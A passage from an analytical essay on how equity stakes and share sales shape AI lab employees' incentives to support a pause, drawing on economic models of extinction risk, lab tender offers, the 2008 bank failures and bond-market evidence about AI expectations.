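His main measure is the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption. In his notation, c is consumption and u(c) is the wellbeing it brings:

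v(c) = u(c) ÷ (u′(c) × c)

Here u′(c) is the extra wellbeing from a little more consumption. For an average American, v is about 6, so a year of life is worth about six years of consumption. With γ at 2, v rises almost in proportion to consumption.

In his simplest example, each year of using advanced AI raises consumption by 10% and carries a 1% chance of killing everyone. Society should continue until v reaches 10, which is the growth rate divided by the yearly risk. If γ is 1, it should continue for 40 years, by which time consumption has risen 55-fold and the total chance of extinction is one in three. If γ is 2, it should stop after four and a half years, at a total risk of 4%. If the yearly risk is 2% instead, the ratio is 5, which is below v's starting value of 6, so society should never start.

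Jones also calculates the largest one-off risk of extinction that would be acceptable in exchange for permanent growth of 10% a year instead of 2%. It is 35% when γ is close to 1, 4.9% when γ is 2, and 1.9% when γ is 3. Even unlimited consumption would justify a risk of only 7.1% when γ is 2 and 2.6% when γ is 3.

He concludes that rich people should be less willing to take such gambles. His wellbeing functions can be used to compare the employee, who consumes about seven times the average, with an average American. The table shows how much of their consumption each would give up permanently to cut a 10% chance of death to 5%:

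| | γ = 1 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average American | 27% | 24% | 22% |
| The employee | 34% | 72% | 83% |

If γ is 2, she should therefore accept a pause that halves the risk even if it costs her most of her money. She would still live on about twice the average.

This conclusion is weaker for someone who wants money to give away or to influence what happens after AGI, rather than to spend on herself. She may find the tenth million almost as useful as the first, so she would have less reason to sacrifice it for safety, although she too would need to be alive to direct its use.

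Jones's later paper counts only the interests of people alive today and finds that spending at least 1% of national income a year on reducing AI risk is usually justified. With a 1% risk of extinction and his other central assumptions, the optimal share is 15.8%. Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, accepts the main conclusion but notes that Jones doesn't say who would do the spending. In a unilateral pause, one lab's shareholders would bear much of the cost, while everyone else would get the extra safety for free.

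### When delay costs lives

But Jones finds that if AI also halved the ordinary death rate, the acceptable risk would rise from 4.9% to 29% when γ is 2. Longer life doesn't lose its value the way extra consumption does, so it can justify a much larger risk.

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares humanity to a patient who will die without risky surgery. He assumes that people now have 40 years left on average, but might live about 1,400 years if superintelligence cured ageing. On life expectancy alone, launching superintelligence immediately would then be better than never launching it, unless the risk of killing everyone exceeded about 97%.

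A pause is a choice about when to launch, so the 97% figure doesn't apply to it. When Bostrom assumes that safety improves with time, waiting is often worthwhile if the initial risk is high, though usually for less than ten years. A short wait is enough if safety improves very quickly. If it hardly improves, waiting mostly means more people die of other causes first. Under many of the assumptions he tries, the best plan is to reach AGI quickly and then pause briefly before full deployment.

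His argument is weaker for the employee than for an older person. An average of 40 years left implies a death rate of about 2.5% a year, or 0.6% over a three-month pause. If she is in her thirties and healthy, her own risk over three months is about 0.05%. A coordinated pause that cut AI risk by four percentage points would be well worth that risk. A delay of several decades might not be, because she might die before it ended.

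*‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’* (Houlden, 2024) extends Jones's model to how long to pause. A coding error in the post's original results hid some cases where pausing was the best choice, as a correction in August 2025 showed.

### Common mistakes

A pause must remove more risk to raise the expected value of a stake if the shares would keep some of their value after some disasters. People often assume that the only bad outcome is a catastrophe that leaves the shares worthless. If instead half of the employee's 10% risk consists of disasters after which her shares keep half their value, a three-month pause with s = 1 must remove about 30% of the risk, rather than 22%, to raise the expected value of her stake. A one-year pause would lower it even if it removed all of the risk.

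Another easy mistake is to assume that s is 1. A three-month pause that halves her risk raises the value of her stake by about $280,000 if the lab loses no value, but if the lab loses more than 3% of its value, the pause leaves her worse off. The opposite mistake is to argue against a coordinated pause by citing what it would cost one lab to pause by itself. In a coordinated pause, s might be close to 1 or even above it.

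People sometimes count their own survival as part of what their equity is worth. Suppose a three-month pause halves the risk but costs the lab a fifth of its value. An employee's shares lose about $1.6 million in expected value, while her better chance of living is worth $3.6 million to her. She should therefore support the pause, though her shares make her less keen on it than she would be with the same money in government bonds.

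## How selling shares early changes the stake

The calculations so far assume that the employee keeps all her shares. Many lab staff have sold some of theirs, and others could have sold but didn't. Selling changes how much an employee would lose from a pause and how much she would gain if a pause prevented a disaster.

### What cash protects against

An employee who fears extinction can sell her shares early and use the money while she is alive, although cash is as useless as shares if everyone dies. If she sells $3 million of shares and extinction comes five years later, she has had five years to enjoy the money or give it away, perhaps to people trying to prevent the catastrophe. This benefit is probably modest for someone who planned to live on the money for decades.

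Selling does protect her from events that hurt the lab but leave people alive and money useful, such as a stock market crash, a lawsuit, a seizure at a low price or a pause. Someone who sold TEPCO shares the week before the Fukushima accident avoided a 93% loss.

Cash gives less protection if AI systems or a few powerful people take control, because they might not honour bank balances any more than shares. Selling early also works out badly if capital becomes much more valuable after AGI, because the employee has given up most of the gain.

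### Selling none, 30% or 80%

Suppose the employee can sell at today's price and keeps the proceeds in cash. The table shows how much usable wealth her original $10 million would leave her, in millions of dollars. It ignores interest and tax. (Tax could take more than a third of a large gain in California, but she would owe tax on a later sale too.)

| Outcome | Sells nothing | Sells 30% | Sells 80% |
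|---|---|---|---|
| AGI makes the shares 30 times as valuable | 300 | 213 | 68 |
| The share price stays the same | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| A pause costs the lab a fifth of its value | 8 | 8.6 | 9.6 |
| A disaster halves the share price | 5 | 6.5 | 9 |
| The lab goes bankrupt | 0 | 3 | 8 |
| Human extinction | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Selling 80% of her shares cuts her loss in the pause from $2 million to $400,000. It also cuts her financial reason to prevent a survivable disaster by 80%. If the disaster would halve the share price and a pause lowered its chance from 10% to 5%, the pause would save her $250,000 on average if she had sold nothing, but only $50,000 if she had sold 80%.

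Selling some of her shares doesn't change whether a pause that only prevents survivable disasters is good for her financially, because the costs and benefits shrink together. A pause that would lose her money when she holds $10 million of shares would still do so after she sells down to $2 million.

Extinction is different, because a lower risk also makes her more likely to be alive to spend her cash. The three-month pause that halves a 10% risk of extinction and costs the lab a fifth of its value lowers the expected value of $10 million in shares by about $1.6 million. But it raises the expected value of $8 million in cash by $400,000, because her chance of being able to use it rises from 90% to 95%. The pause costs her about $1.6 million if she has sold nothing and about $960,000 if she has sold 30%. If she has sold 80%, she gains about $80,000. She breaks even at about 76%.

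The argument that shares will be worthless if advanced AI goes badly is a stronger case for a pause when made to someone who has sold most of her shares. A pause makes both her cash and her shares more likely to be useful, but it lowers the value of only the shares.

Selling matters even more once she also counts her own life, which she values at the earlier figure of $72 million. To be worthwhile, the same pause has to cut the risk of extinction by at least 2.5 percentage points if she has sold nothing, 1.7 points if she has sold 30% of her shares, and half a point if she has sold 80%. In the earlier example, a pause by her lab alone cut the risk by about 1.4 points, so she should support that pause only if she has sold more than about two-fifths of her shares.

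### How selling affects caution

In Jones's model, richer people should be less willing to risk their lives for more money. A rising share price makes staff richer on paper, and selling shares gives them money they can live on. Someone with $8 million in the bank doesn't need her lab to succeed, so she can support a pause or resign in protest without worrying much about her finances.

But selling also makes risks to the company easier to accept. Take the earlier gamble, with a 95% chance of adding 10% to the lab's value and a 5% chance of ruining the lab. If she has $500,000 in savings and keeps all her shares, the gamble is as bad for her as a certain loss of about $670,000. If she sells 30% of her shares first, it is as good as a certain gain of about $67,000, because ruin would still leave her with $3.5 million. If she sells 80%, it is as good as a certain gain of about $78,000.

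Her fear of ruin gave her a reason to oppose the gamble, which also helped protect outsiders. Once she has sold some shares, she no longer has that reason, although the gamble could harm outsiders just as much. If the 5% were a chance of extinction, her savings would not help her, and she would have as much reason to object as she did before selling.

### The weeks before a sale

Suppose the employee plans to sell 30% of her shares in December. If the lab announces a pause in November and the price falls by 20%, she gets $600,000 less for them than if it had waited until January. Just before a sale, she has a financial reason to want bad news delayed, such as a pause, a failed safety test or a report of an accident. Her response might be as small as putting off an awkward conversation with her manager.

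Buyers in a tender offer might lower their price or withdraw if there is bad news. OpenAI's staff had a sale pending in November 2023, when the board fired Sam Altman.

Once a company is public, American law forbids staff to trade on important information that the company hasn't published. An employee who knew that her lab was about to pause would have to wait to sell her shares until the announcement had affected the price.

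### What staff have sold

OpenAI and Anthropic have held several large sales for their staff:

| Sale | Valuation | Who could sell | Amount sold | How much staff chose to sell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, October 2025 | $500 billion | Current and former staff with at least two years at the company, up to $30 million each | $6.6 billion | About two-thirds of the $10.3 billion the company had authorised |
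| Anthropic, early 2026 | $350 billion | Some employees | Less than $6 billion | Less than investors wanted to buy |
| OpenAI, August 2026 | $852 billion | Current and former staff | About $7 billion | Not published |

The October 2025 sale made OpenAI the world's most valuable start-up, ahead of SpaceX (Ghaffary, *OpenAI valuation reaches $500 billion, topping Musk’s SpaceX*, 2025). Fortune (2025) reports the two-year rule and adds that OpenAI's investors could not sell in this round. The company first planned to let staff sell $6 billion in shares, then raised the limit to $10.3 billion (Newsio, *OpenAI wraps $6.6 billion share sale at $500 billion valuation*, 2025).

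More than 600 people took part in OpenAI's share sale. Parameter's *75 OpenAI Workers Hit $30 Million Jackpot in Pre-IPO Share Sale* reports that OpenAI raised the limit per person from $10 million to $30 million, and that about 75 people sold the full amount. Together, those 75 would have sold about $2.25 billion in shares, a third of the total. The others sold about $8 million each on average, so a typical seller may have had about as much money at stake as the example employee.

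Many of the sellers also moved remaining shares into donor-advised funds, according to Particle.news' *OpenAI Employees Sell $6.6 Billion in Shares in Pre-IPO Tender*. These are charitable accounts that give the donor an immediate tax deduction and let her recommend grants later. She can't take the money back, so if a pause lowers the share price, the charities she would have supported bear the loss. She may care about that loss as much as if the money were still hers.

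Before the August 2026 buyback, OpenAI had brought in investors such as Thrive Capital and SoftBank to buy the shares, 金融界 reports. In smaller sales, OpenAI's staff sold about $1.5 billion of shares in 2024, and SoftBank separately bought $1 billion of their shares in 2025 at a $300 billion valuation. Wilson (2026) estimates in *AI liquidity* that staff at the two labs had cashed out a total of $14 billion by June 2026.

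### Why some staff held on

Anthropic began planning its employee share sale in February 2026 (Bloomberg's *Anthropic Plans Employee Tender Offer at $350 Billion Valuation* (2026)). When the sale closed in April, staff had sold less than the $6 billion investors wanted to buy, because many preferred to keep their shares until the IPO (Ben's Bites' *Anthropic completes an employee tender offer at a $350B valuation*).

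Staff who kept their shares had good reason to expect a higher price. Drecksler (2026), in *Anthropic closes tender offer below its $6B target as employees hold shares*, notes that Anthropic's revenue had risen from a yearly rate of $19 billion to more than $30 billion in about a month. Augment's *Anthropic's tender priced at $350B. The market said $1T* argues that the low take-up showed the price was too low and that staff were betting on a higher valuation at the IPO. Augment runs a marketplace for private shares, so it has an interest in persuading people that company-run sales underprice them, but staff who waited did very well. In late May a funding round valued Anthropic at $965 billion (Washington Examiner's *AI giant Anthropic files to go public*), up from $350 billion in the tender. Some of the increase came from the new money, but the price of each share had probably more than doubled.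 An employee who sold $3 million of shares in April therefore gave up shares that were probably worth more than $6 million two months later.

The low take-up suggests that many of Anthropic's staff did not expect a crash, a crippling lawsuit or a costly pause within a few months. If they had, they would probably have sold as much as they could.

Whether employees sold shares in April is much weaker evidence about whether they feared extinction. Suppose an employee puts the risk at 10%, spread evenly over the next decade. The chance of extinction in the seven months between the April sale and the November IPO would then be about 0.6%. She could reasonably ignore that if she expected the share price to double, and cash wouldn't have saved her anyway. Someone who expected the world to end within a year or two would have had a better reason to sell, because she would want to spend the money soon.

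OpenAI's October 2025 sale is harder to interpret. Staff left a third of the authorised amount unsold, but the 75 people who reached the limit may have wanted to sell more. Others may have had enough money or wanted to avoid a large tax bill that year.

Selling also affects who is left with a large stake. Staff who are optimistic about their lab tend to keep their shares, while those who doubt its prospects tend to sell. The optimists therefore have the most to lose from a unilateral pause, and the doubters can support one at little financial cost. If the people with the largest remaining stakes oppose a pause, optimism may explain their opposition just as well as money does.

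### When Anthropic's staff can sell

Anthropic's IPO gave staff a bigger opportunity than all the sales in the table combined. The 315 million shares that non-founder insiders could sell on the first day of trading were worth about $26 billion at the offer price. More shares become eligible on these dates, according to the prospectus figures in MarketWatch:

| Date | Maximum number of shares released |
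|---|---|
| First day of trading | 315 million |
| December 15, 2026 | 303 million |
| January 5, 2027 | 303 million |
| January 19, 2027 | 353 million |
| February 2, 2027 | 353 million |
| Second full trading day after the annual results | 1.7 billion |
| Roughly every two weeks after each later earnings report | The rest, in stages |

The first release covered non-founder directors and officers, and current and former employees and consultants. Later releases seem to include investors' shares too. *Anthropic Filing Outlines Early Resale Dates as Selby Warns on AI Market* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that a November 10 version of the filing limited the first release to 10% of the group's locked-up holdings. That implies total holdings of a little over 3 billion shares, options and stock units, which fits the figures for staff equity in Anthropic's filings.

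If the example employee worked at Anthropic, she could probably have sold about $1 million of her $10 million stake on the first day. If the later releases are shared evenly among everyone with locked-up shares, she could sell about 18% of her stake by February 2 and almost 30% after the annual results. She couldn't sell 80% until well into 2027, so she would still be heavily exposed to a pause for most of the coming year.

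In August, Anthropic was working on a different plan that would let existing shareholders sell some stock in the IPO itself, and was also considering longer lock-ups than usual (The Information's *Anthropic Considers Letting Shareholders Sell In IPO, Departing from SpaceX Playbook*).

The shares opened at $111.50 on the first day of trading and ended that week at $88.30 on Friday, November 20. A person who sold at the opening price received 26% more per share than one who waited until Friday's close. Investors traded 857 million shares on the first day, but nobody outside the company knows how many of them came from staff.

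Michael Kramer, the fund manager who wrote the MarketWatch article, expects the price to drift lower if many holders sell as their shares are released. Staff who expect this have a reason to sell before their colleagues. Keeping their shares recently hurt employees of the AI chipmaker Cerebras, whose stock had fallen sharply six months after its IPO (The Information's *Cerebras’ Lockups Hold a Lesson for Anthropic Employees*).

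Releasing shares in stages may also make the incentive to avoid bad news last longer. Staff might worry about the share price for a few weeks around a single release date, but if the lab releases shares every few weeks, some staff will nearly always be about to sell.

### Advice from a researcher who couldn't sell

Andrew Ho left OpenAI in July 2026 after eight months as a researcher. The next morning he told his former colleagues on X that he would "strongly recommend taking liquidity if you're eligible for tender offers". He thought OpenAI's valuation was unlikely to double after an IPO but might well fall by half.

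Ho had about $700,000 in OpenAI shares, a large part of his wealth, and couldn't sell them until after an IPO and a lock-up. "So I'm just stuck," he told Roytburg (2026), in *‘I’m just stuck’*. He had worked at the company for only eight months, so he would not have qualified for the October 2025 sale either. His advice could only hurt the value of his own shares, which makes it more believable that he meant it. But he was also starting a company to sell training data to the labs, and his pessimism about their current methods suited that business.

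He worried that cheap competitors would force the labs to spend ever more on each new model without earning enough to cover it. He also doubted that AI systems would soon be able to improve themselves, because he thought they chose experiments badly. Neither reason involved catastrophe. An employee who agreed with him would expect a smaller payoff from AGI, at least in the near future, and would have a good reason to sell regardless of her views on extinction.

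So far, OpenAI's staff would have done better to ignore him, since the company's reported valuation rose by nearly half between the August buyback and November. But he was mainly warning about the price after an IPO, which OpenAI has not had yet. Staff who kept their shares are still exposed to the fall he described, and they can't cash in the gain until another sale.

### Bear Stearns and Lehman Brothers

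The investment banks Bear Stearns and Lehman Brothers collapsed in 2008 after heavy losses tied to American mortgages. Their chief executives each lost more than $900 million on paper. Many commentators concluded that pay couldn't have encouraged the risks, because nobody would knowingly gamble away such a fortune.

Bebchuk, Cohen and Spamann (2010), in *The Wages of Failure*, checked how much the top five executives at each bank had taken out before the collapse:

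| | Bear Stearns | Lehman Brothers |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the five executives' holdings at the start of 2000 | about $800 million | about $600 million |
| Cash bonuses, 2000–2008 | $327 million | $164 million |
| Net proceeds from selling shares and options, 2000–2008 | $1.1 billion | $850 million |
| Chief executive's paper loss from the 2007 peak | just over $900 million | $931 million |

Both groups made large net gains, although shareholders who held their shares throughout lost most or all of their money. The executives would have made far more if the banks had survived, but they kept every bonus, even though most of the profits those bonuses were based on disappeared.

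By 2007 they had also sold a little over half of their shares, taking the total as those sold plus those they still held in 2008. At Bear Stearns, the chief executive had sold about a third, while three of his colleagues had together sold 83%. These figures are close to the 30% and 80% in the employee's example. Both banks made executives wait five years before selling stock awards, but the executives still sold shares every year.

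Bebchuk and colleagues accept that the executives didn't see the collapse coming, since they would otherwise have sold all their shares. They argue that people who sell regularly can profit from decisions that raise the share price now and increase the risk of a disaster later. The executives might have taken the same risks by mistake, but they had no financial reason to be careful about the distant future.

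In *Bank CEO Incentives and the Credit Crisis*, Fahlenbrach and Stulz (2010) studied the chief executives of 95 financial companies. At the end of 2006, the median chief executive held shares and options in his own company worth more than eight times his total pay that year. As a group, they didn't sell or hedge their shares as the crisis approached, and they lost very large sums.

Banks whose chief executives had larger stakes did worse. When the amount a chief executive stood to gain or lose from a change in the share price was one standard deviation higher, the bank's return to shareholders in 2007 and 2008 was 9.6 percentage points lower. Fahlenbrach and Stulz think the chief executives took risks they wrongly believed were good for shareholders. The result doesn't prove that large stakes caused the losses, because banks that grew quickly before the crisis may have had both richer chief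 executives and riskier loans.

Bhagat and Bolton (2011) treat the two studies as competing explanations, one based on bad incentives and the other on unforeseen risks. Both could be partly right, because an executive can sell half of his shares for ordinary reasons and still badly misjudge the half he keeps.

Fahlenbrach and Stulz's study gives reason not to treat staff's unsold shares as evidence that a lab is safe. Bank chiefs knew their businesses well, had fortunes at stake, and still missed the danger. Lab staff may be better prepared in one respect, since many openly discuss the possibility of catastrophe. But most have much less control over their company than a bank chief does, so even those who see a danger may be unable to prevent it.

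Bebchuk and colleagues' argument applies to lab staff if they can sell shares after a risky decision pays off but before anything goes wrong. Suppose the gamble described earlier raises the share price by 10% immediately, while the 5% chance of ruin comes two years later. An employee who keeps all her shares gains $450,000 on average. Her average gain rises to $615,000 if she sells 30% at the higher price, and to $890,000 if she sells 80%. If the ruin is extinction, selling early helps her only through what she spends in those two years.

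The advantage also depends on buyers not noticing the risk. If they understood it, they would pay only 4.5% more for the shares, and she would gain $450,000 however many she sold. Fahlenbrach and Stulz similarly argue that when a bank's share price properly reflects future risks, an executive who cares about today's price also has a reason to care about the long term.

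## What market prices reveal about catastrophe and pauses

Investors can price some of a lab's risks reasonably well. Traders who think others underestimate the chance of a ruinous lawsuit can bet against the shares and profit when the lawsuit comes. But a trader who is sure of human extinction in 2030 can profit from betting on it only if others come to agree with her before then, because nobody will be alive to collect afterwards.

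### Why a share price is a poor gauge of extinction

Suppose investors expect a share to pay $100 in ten years. Discounted at 5% a year, it is worth about $61 today. If they come to believe there is a 10% chance that everyone dies before then, its value falls to about $55. But a bond that promises $100 on the same date also loses 10% of its value, as does every other asset that pays out then. The share's price relative to the bond's stays the same, so investors have no reason to swap one for the other.

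Investors who expect extinction have a reason to save less and spend more now. If enough of them did so, long-lived assets would all fall in price together, which is the same as a rise in long-term interest rates. Economists looking for signs of this expectation have therefore mostly studied bonds.

### The interest-rate test

*AGI and the EMH* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) proposed the test, which uses the real interest rate, meaning the rate after subtracting inflation. People have less need to save if they expect AI to make them much richer or to kill them. When people save less, there is less money to lend, so the real interest rate rises.

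A standard formula for this is

real interest rate ≈ ρ + γg + d

where ρ is people's impatience, g is the yearly growth of consumption, d is the yearly chance of extinction, and γ, as in Jones's model, measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. With ρ at 1% and γ at 1, it gives these rates:

| What investors expect over the next ten years | Real interest rate |
|---|---|
| 2% growth a year, no risk of extinction | 3% |
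| 2% growth a year, 10% total risk of extinction | about 4% |
| 2% growth a year, 25% total risk of extinction | about 6% |
| 30% growth a year, no risk of extinction | 31% |

In 2023, real interest rates on 30- to 50-year loans were low. Chow and colleagues concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely for decades or investors were badly wrong about it.

Real rates have risen since then. Ten-year US inflation-protected government bonds yielded 2.95% in early December 2026 (Lange, *10-Year TIPS Now Yield 2.95% Above Inflation*, 2026). In July, an auction yield of 2.44% was already the highest since 2008 (Eastmoney, *美国10年期TIPS中标收益率创2008年以来新高*, 2026). In a March interview, when the 30-year real rate was about 2.75%, Halperin thought that rate was far too low to suggest that investors expected growth of 30% a year soon, but he accepted that interest rates could hardly show whether they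 expected 5% (Mercatus Center, *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI*, 2026).

The test is also too blunt to detect the example employee's 10% risk. If every investor agreed with her and assumed the risk was spread over ten years, the ten-year real rate would be only about one percentage point higher. That rate rose by 0.29 points in ten days in November (EconoTimes' *U.S. Real Treasury Yield Reaches 2.92%, Setting a Benchmark for Bitcoin*, 2026). The formula also leaves out forces that can shift rates by several points. The 30-year real rate was −0.44% in November 2021, according to Multpl's *30 Year Real Interest Rate* (2026), and hardly anyone can have expected consumption to shrink for 30 years. So today's rates are good evidence that most investors don't expect explosive growth or near-certain doom within a few years, but they are compatible with a 10%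 risk.

Growth might also raise rates less than the formula implies. *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (Marginal Revolution blog, 2025) objects that economic growth "is not really one thing". If AI leads to goods that no money can buy today, such as a cure for ageing, people might want to save more to afford them.

*Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) models how interest rates would respond if people believed that capital will matter more after AGI. It assumes that the richer a household is when AI replaces labour, the more automated labour it will control. In the main scenarios, competition for wealth pushes one-year interest rates to between 10% and 16%. Actual rates are far lower, so if the model is right, few investors are acting on a strong version of this belief.

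### Bond yields around model releases

Economists can also look at how interest rates change when investors learn something new about AI. *Pricing Transformative AI* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) studied 15 dates in 2023 and 2024 when labs released major models. Long-term yields fell by more than 0.12 percentage points on average. They should have risen if the releases had made investors expect explosive growth or extinction sooner.

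The July 2026 revision, Andrews and Farboodi's *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, covers 30 release dates between November 2022 and December 2025. Yields again fell, by more than 0.1 percentage points for some bonds, and stayed lower for about six weeks. To check whether this was chance, they repeated the analysis 5,000 times with random dates from the same years. After adjusting for the number of bonds tested, they found that a change as large as the one over 15 trading days either side of a release would occur by chance about 4% of the time. Over 30 days either side, it would occur 13% of the time, so the evidence for a lasting effect is weaker.

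They then split the releases by whether forecasters on Metaculus, a website where people forecast future events, expected AGI sooner afterward. Yields fell clearly around the 17 releases followed by earlier AGI forecasts and did not change significantly around the other 13.

Bond prices don't show that new models reassured investors about extinction. Andrews and Farboodi found that the prices of longer-term ordinary government bonds changed relative to those of inflation-protected ones. A change in the probability of extinction can't explain this by itself, because extinction would make both kinds of bond equally worthless. Prices also can't be used to distinguish fear of extinction from hope of unlimited abundance, because savings would be useless in both cases.

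In the simplest model, the average release lowered investors' estimate of the yearly chance of one of these extremes by about 0.1 percentage points, lowered expected growth by about 0.05 points, or did some of both. If only the first explanation applied, the drop over 30 releases would total 2.9 points, so investors must have started with an estimate of at least 2.9% a year, or roughly one in four over a decade. This is hard to believe, because the ten-year real rate was only about 1.5% in late 2022.

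Other explanations don't involve extinction at all:

- AI may enrich people who already save a lot, and their extra savings push rates down.
- Workers who fear for their wages may buy safe bonds. Maresca has used a similar idea in a newer model, in which AI lowers interest rates.
- Faster growth may make it easier for the government to repay its debt, as Kung, Lustig and Paron argue in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* (2026). However, Andrews and Farboodi found little change in the cost of insuring against an American default.

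The result also depends on which models economists count. Björkegren (2025), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, added open models, which anyone can download and run. Yields fell by about 0.1 points around releases of closed models and rose by about as much around open ones, so the overall effect was close to zero. The two kinds of model use similar technology, and he suggests that investors may be reacting to who will profit from AI.

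In the newest test, *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r*?*, Christensen and Rudebusch (2026) asked why the long-run real interest rate has risen by about one point since 2020. They added up the changes in four estimates of that rate during the three days around each major AI release. The estimates fell by a total of 0.23 to 0.35 points over those days, so news about AI models does not explain the rise. News about government budgets explains about a fifth of it, and they call the rest a puzzle.

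Professional investors disagree about the cause too. Strategists at the bank ING attribute about a fifth of the recent rise in long-term yields to AI, mostly because investors expect faster growth (The News International's *AI is quietly driving US Treasury yields higher*, 2026). The economist Robin Brooks blames budget deficits (*Is the AI Buildout Pushing Up Yields?*, 2026). Heavy borrowing to build data centres could also raise rates, even if lenders were not considering extinction.

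### AI shares as insurance

*Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026) describes how fear, as well as optimism, could raise the price of AI shares. In its model, AI may suddenly make the economy much richer while taking income away from the typical investor. AI shares would do well in that situation, so people buy them partly as insurance against losing their income.

His main example works like this:

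1. Each year there is a small chance of an AI shock that raises total consumption by 50%.
2. The typical investor's share of consumption halves, so she consumes 25% less than before.
3. Dividends from AI companies become 3.2 times as large. Dividends from other companies grow by only 20%.
4. Because the investor is poorer, an extra dollar is worth about 3.2 times as much to her as it was before the shock.

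AI shares therefore pay most when she most needs the money, and she will pay extra for them. The table shows the price of each kind of share as a multiple of its yearly dividend:

| Yearly chance of a shock | Chance that the shock kills everyone | AI shares | Other shares | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0% | 10.4 | 9.8 | 1.1 |
| 0.5% | 0% | 15.5 | 11.1 | 1.4 |
| 1% | 0% | 26.5 | 13.3 | 2.0 |
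| 1% | 20% | 20.5 | 12.0 | 1.7 |

A 1% yearly chance of a shock doubles the price of AI shares relative to other shares, because AI shares serve as insurance against the shock. The possibility of extinction narrows the gap, because the insurance is worthless to investors who die.

Chen, an economist at the Federal Reserve Board, says AI generated everything after the paper's preface except a few corrections and most of an appendix. He supplied an outline and a set of tests, and picked the best of five drafts. He also says the third proposition, about when investors would want to block AI development that would benefit society as a whole, is wrong as written because it holds only if the model leaves out extinction. The AI systems checking the paper missed the error. It doesn't affect the prices in the table, and solving the model's equations again for a 1% chance of a shock without extinction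 gives the same 26.5 and 13.3.

There is little evidence that real investors behave this way. If they did, shares in Nvidia, which makes the chips most labs use, might rise when a new model brings AGI closer. Andrews and Farboodi found that neither Nvidia nor the American stock market moved much differently around model releases than on random dates. High prices for AI shares could simply reflect expected profits.

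Lab staff are in the opposite position from the typical investor in Chen's model. AI share prices rise in the model because outsiders can't buy founders' stakes or shares in private companies, which lab staff own. An employee with $10 million of these shares has far more insurance against AI going badly than she needs, and would sell it at a price raised by other people's fear.

The model also implies that AI shares could fall on news of a pause even if investors welcomed it, because they would need less insurance against a shock. If a pause halved the yearly chance of a shock from 1% to 0.5%, the shares would fall by about 42%, even if the companies' current dividends stayed the same.

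### Price reactions to pause news

To measure the effect of news on a share price, economists compare the price change with what they would expect from the market's movement that day. For example, an open letter in March 2023 asked labs to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for six months, and newspapers around the world covered it on March 29. Nvidia's shares rose 2.2% that day, while the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, rose 1.4%. Nvidia tended to move more than one and a half times as much as the market, so its rise was about what economists would expect without the letter. The memory-chip maker Micron had also just published its results, and its shares rose about 7%, which helped other chip companies' shares. Investors probably expected the labs to ignore the letter, as they did.

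Three similar pieces of news came in the summer and autumn of 2026: the staff letter in July, the chief executives' calls for a slowdown in September, and OpenAI's two short pauses. Nobody seems to have published a careful study of how share prices reacted to them. OpenAI is private and Anthropic was still private then, so a study would have to use listed companies with a large financial interest in the labs. Nvidia sells them chips, Microsoft and SoftBank own part of OpenAI, and Amazon and Alphabet own part of Anthropic.

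The effects would be hard to see in those companies' shares. At a discount rate of 10%, a two-week delay lowers a lab's value by about 0.4% if the lab loses no ground to rivals. Even if a pause lowered a lab's value by 5%, a company whose stake in the lab made up 7% of the company's value would lose only 0.35%. Large technology shares often move by more than that in an hour. A letter from staff should have a smaller effect still, because it only changes the chance of a pause.

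Diesel prices also rose sharply in September 2026, and on the 29th the White House announced its accord with AI companies. The ten-year government bond yield reached 5.34% around the start of October, its highest since 2002. If investors had thought that the calls for a slowdown would delay either explosive growth or extinction, yields should have fallen. They rose, but inflation and budget deficits could easily have hidden a small downward effect.

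*How the AI Sell-Off Reveals Fiscal Strain* (Brooks, 2026) describes a larger reaction to possible restrictions. In the first week of November, AI shares fell heavily as investors worried about tighter regulation and permits for data centres. Restrictions like these would slow the whole industry, somewhat like a coordinated pause. The fall suggests investors expected them to cost AI shareholders more than any added safety was worth. But rules on data centres aren't designed to prevent catastrophe, so investors may have seen no added safety in them.

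Long-term yields hardly moved that week. During an earlier AI scare, on October 15, the ten-year yield had fallen by 0.09 percentage points even though two reports showed higher inflation than expected (Yardeni, 2026, *AI Scare Raises Growth Fears and Lowers Bond Yields*). Bond investors therefore responded differently to two bad days for AI within a month, so we shouldn't conclude much from either response.

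### Anthropic's first weeks of trading

Investors have been able to trade shares in Anthropic, a frontier lab with almost no other business, since November 19. Anthropic sold the shares at $83, and they closed at $97.17 on the first day. They fell below $83 within a week, but by December 4 they were about 45% above the offer price, according to Fortune, or roughly $120.

Changes in the perceived risk of extinction can't explain much of this. For them alone to raise the price by 45%, investors' estimate of the risk would have had to fall from, say, 40% to 13% in a couple of weeks. Also, only about 7% of the outstanding shares were sold in the offering, and lock-ups kept most of the rest off the market, so a fairly small group of enthusiastic buyers could set the price.

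Investors bought $81 billion of these shares after receiving a prospectus that mentions existential risk. They could have taken the warnings seriously and still bought, so the purchases don't show that they disbelieved them.

An investor who thinks there is a 10% risk of extinction can't protect herself by putting her money elsewhere. If she plans to sell within a few months, she can also largely ignore the risk, as staff could when they held their shares until the IPO. Anthropic's next results matter much more to her return.

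The risk of a survivable disaster should lower the price, but it needn't stop anyone from buying. Suppose a buyer thinks the shares have a 25% chance of becoming worthless through a lawsuit or seizure, and are otherwise worth $120. On average they are worth $90 to her, so $83 is a good price. Someone who believes the warnings about AI taking people's jobs might even buy the shares for that reason, as in Chen's model.

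For the same reasons, the employee can't use the share price to check her own 10% estimate. Even if she is sure that other investors have never thought about extinction, her shares aren't necessarily overpriced relative to other assets. But she has a good reason to sell if she thinks those investors are underestimating the risk of lawsuits, government seizure or a costly pause.

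## Whether a financial stake changes how people judge risk

Every calculation so far has assumed that the example employee's shares don't influence her 10% estimate of the chance of catastrophe. But people with money at stake may interpret the same evidence differently, and a small shift in her estimate could change her mind about a pause.

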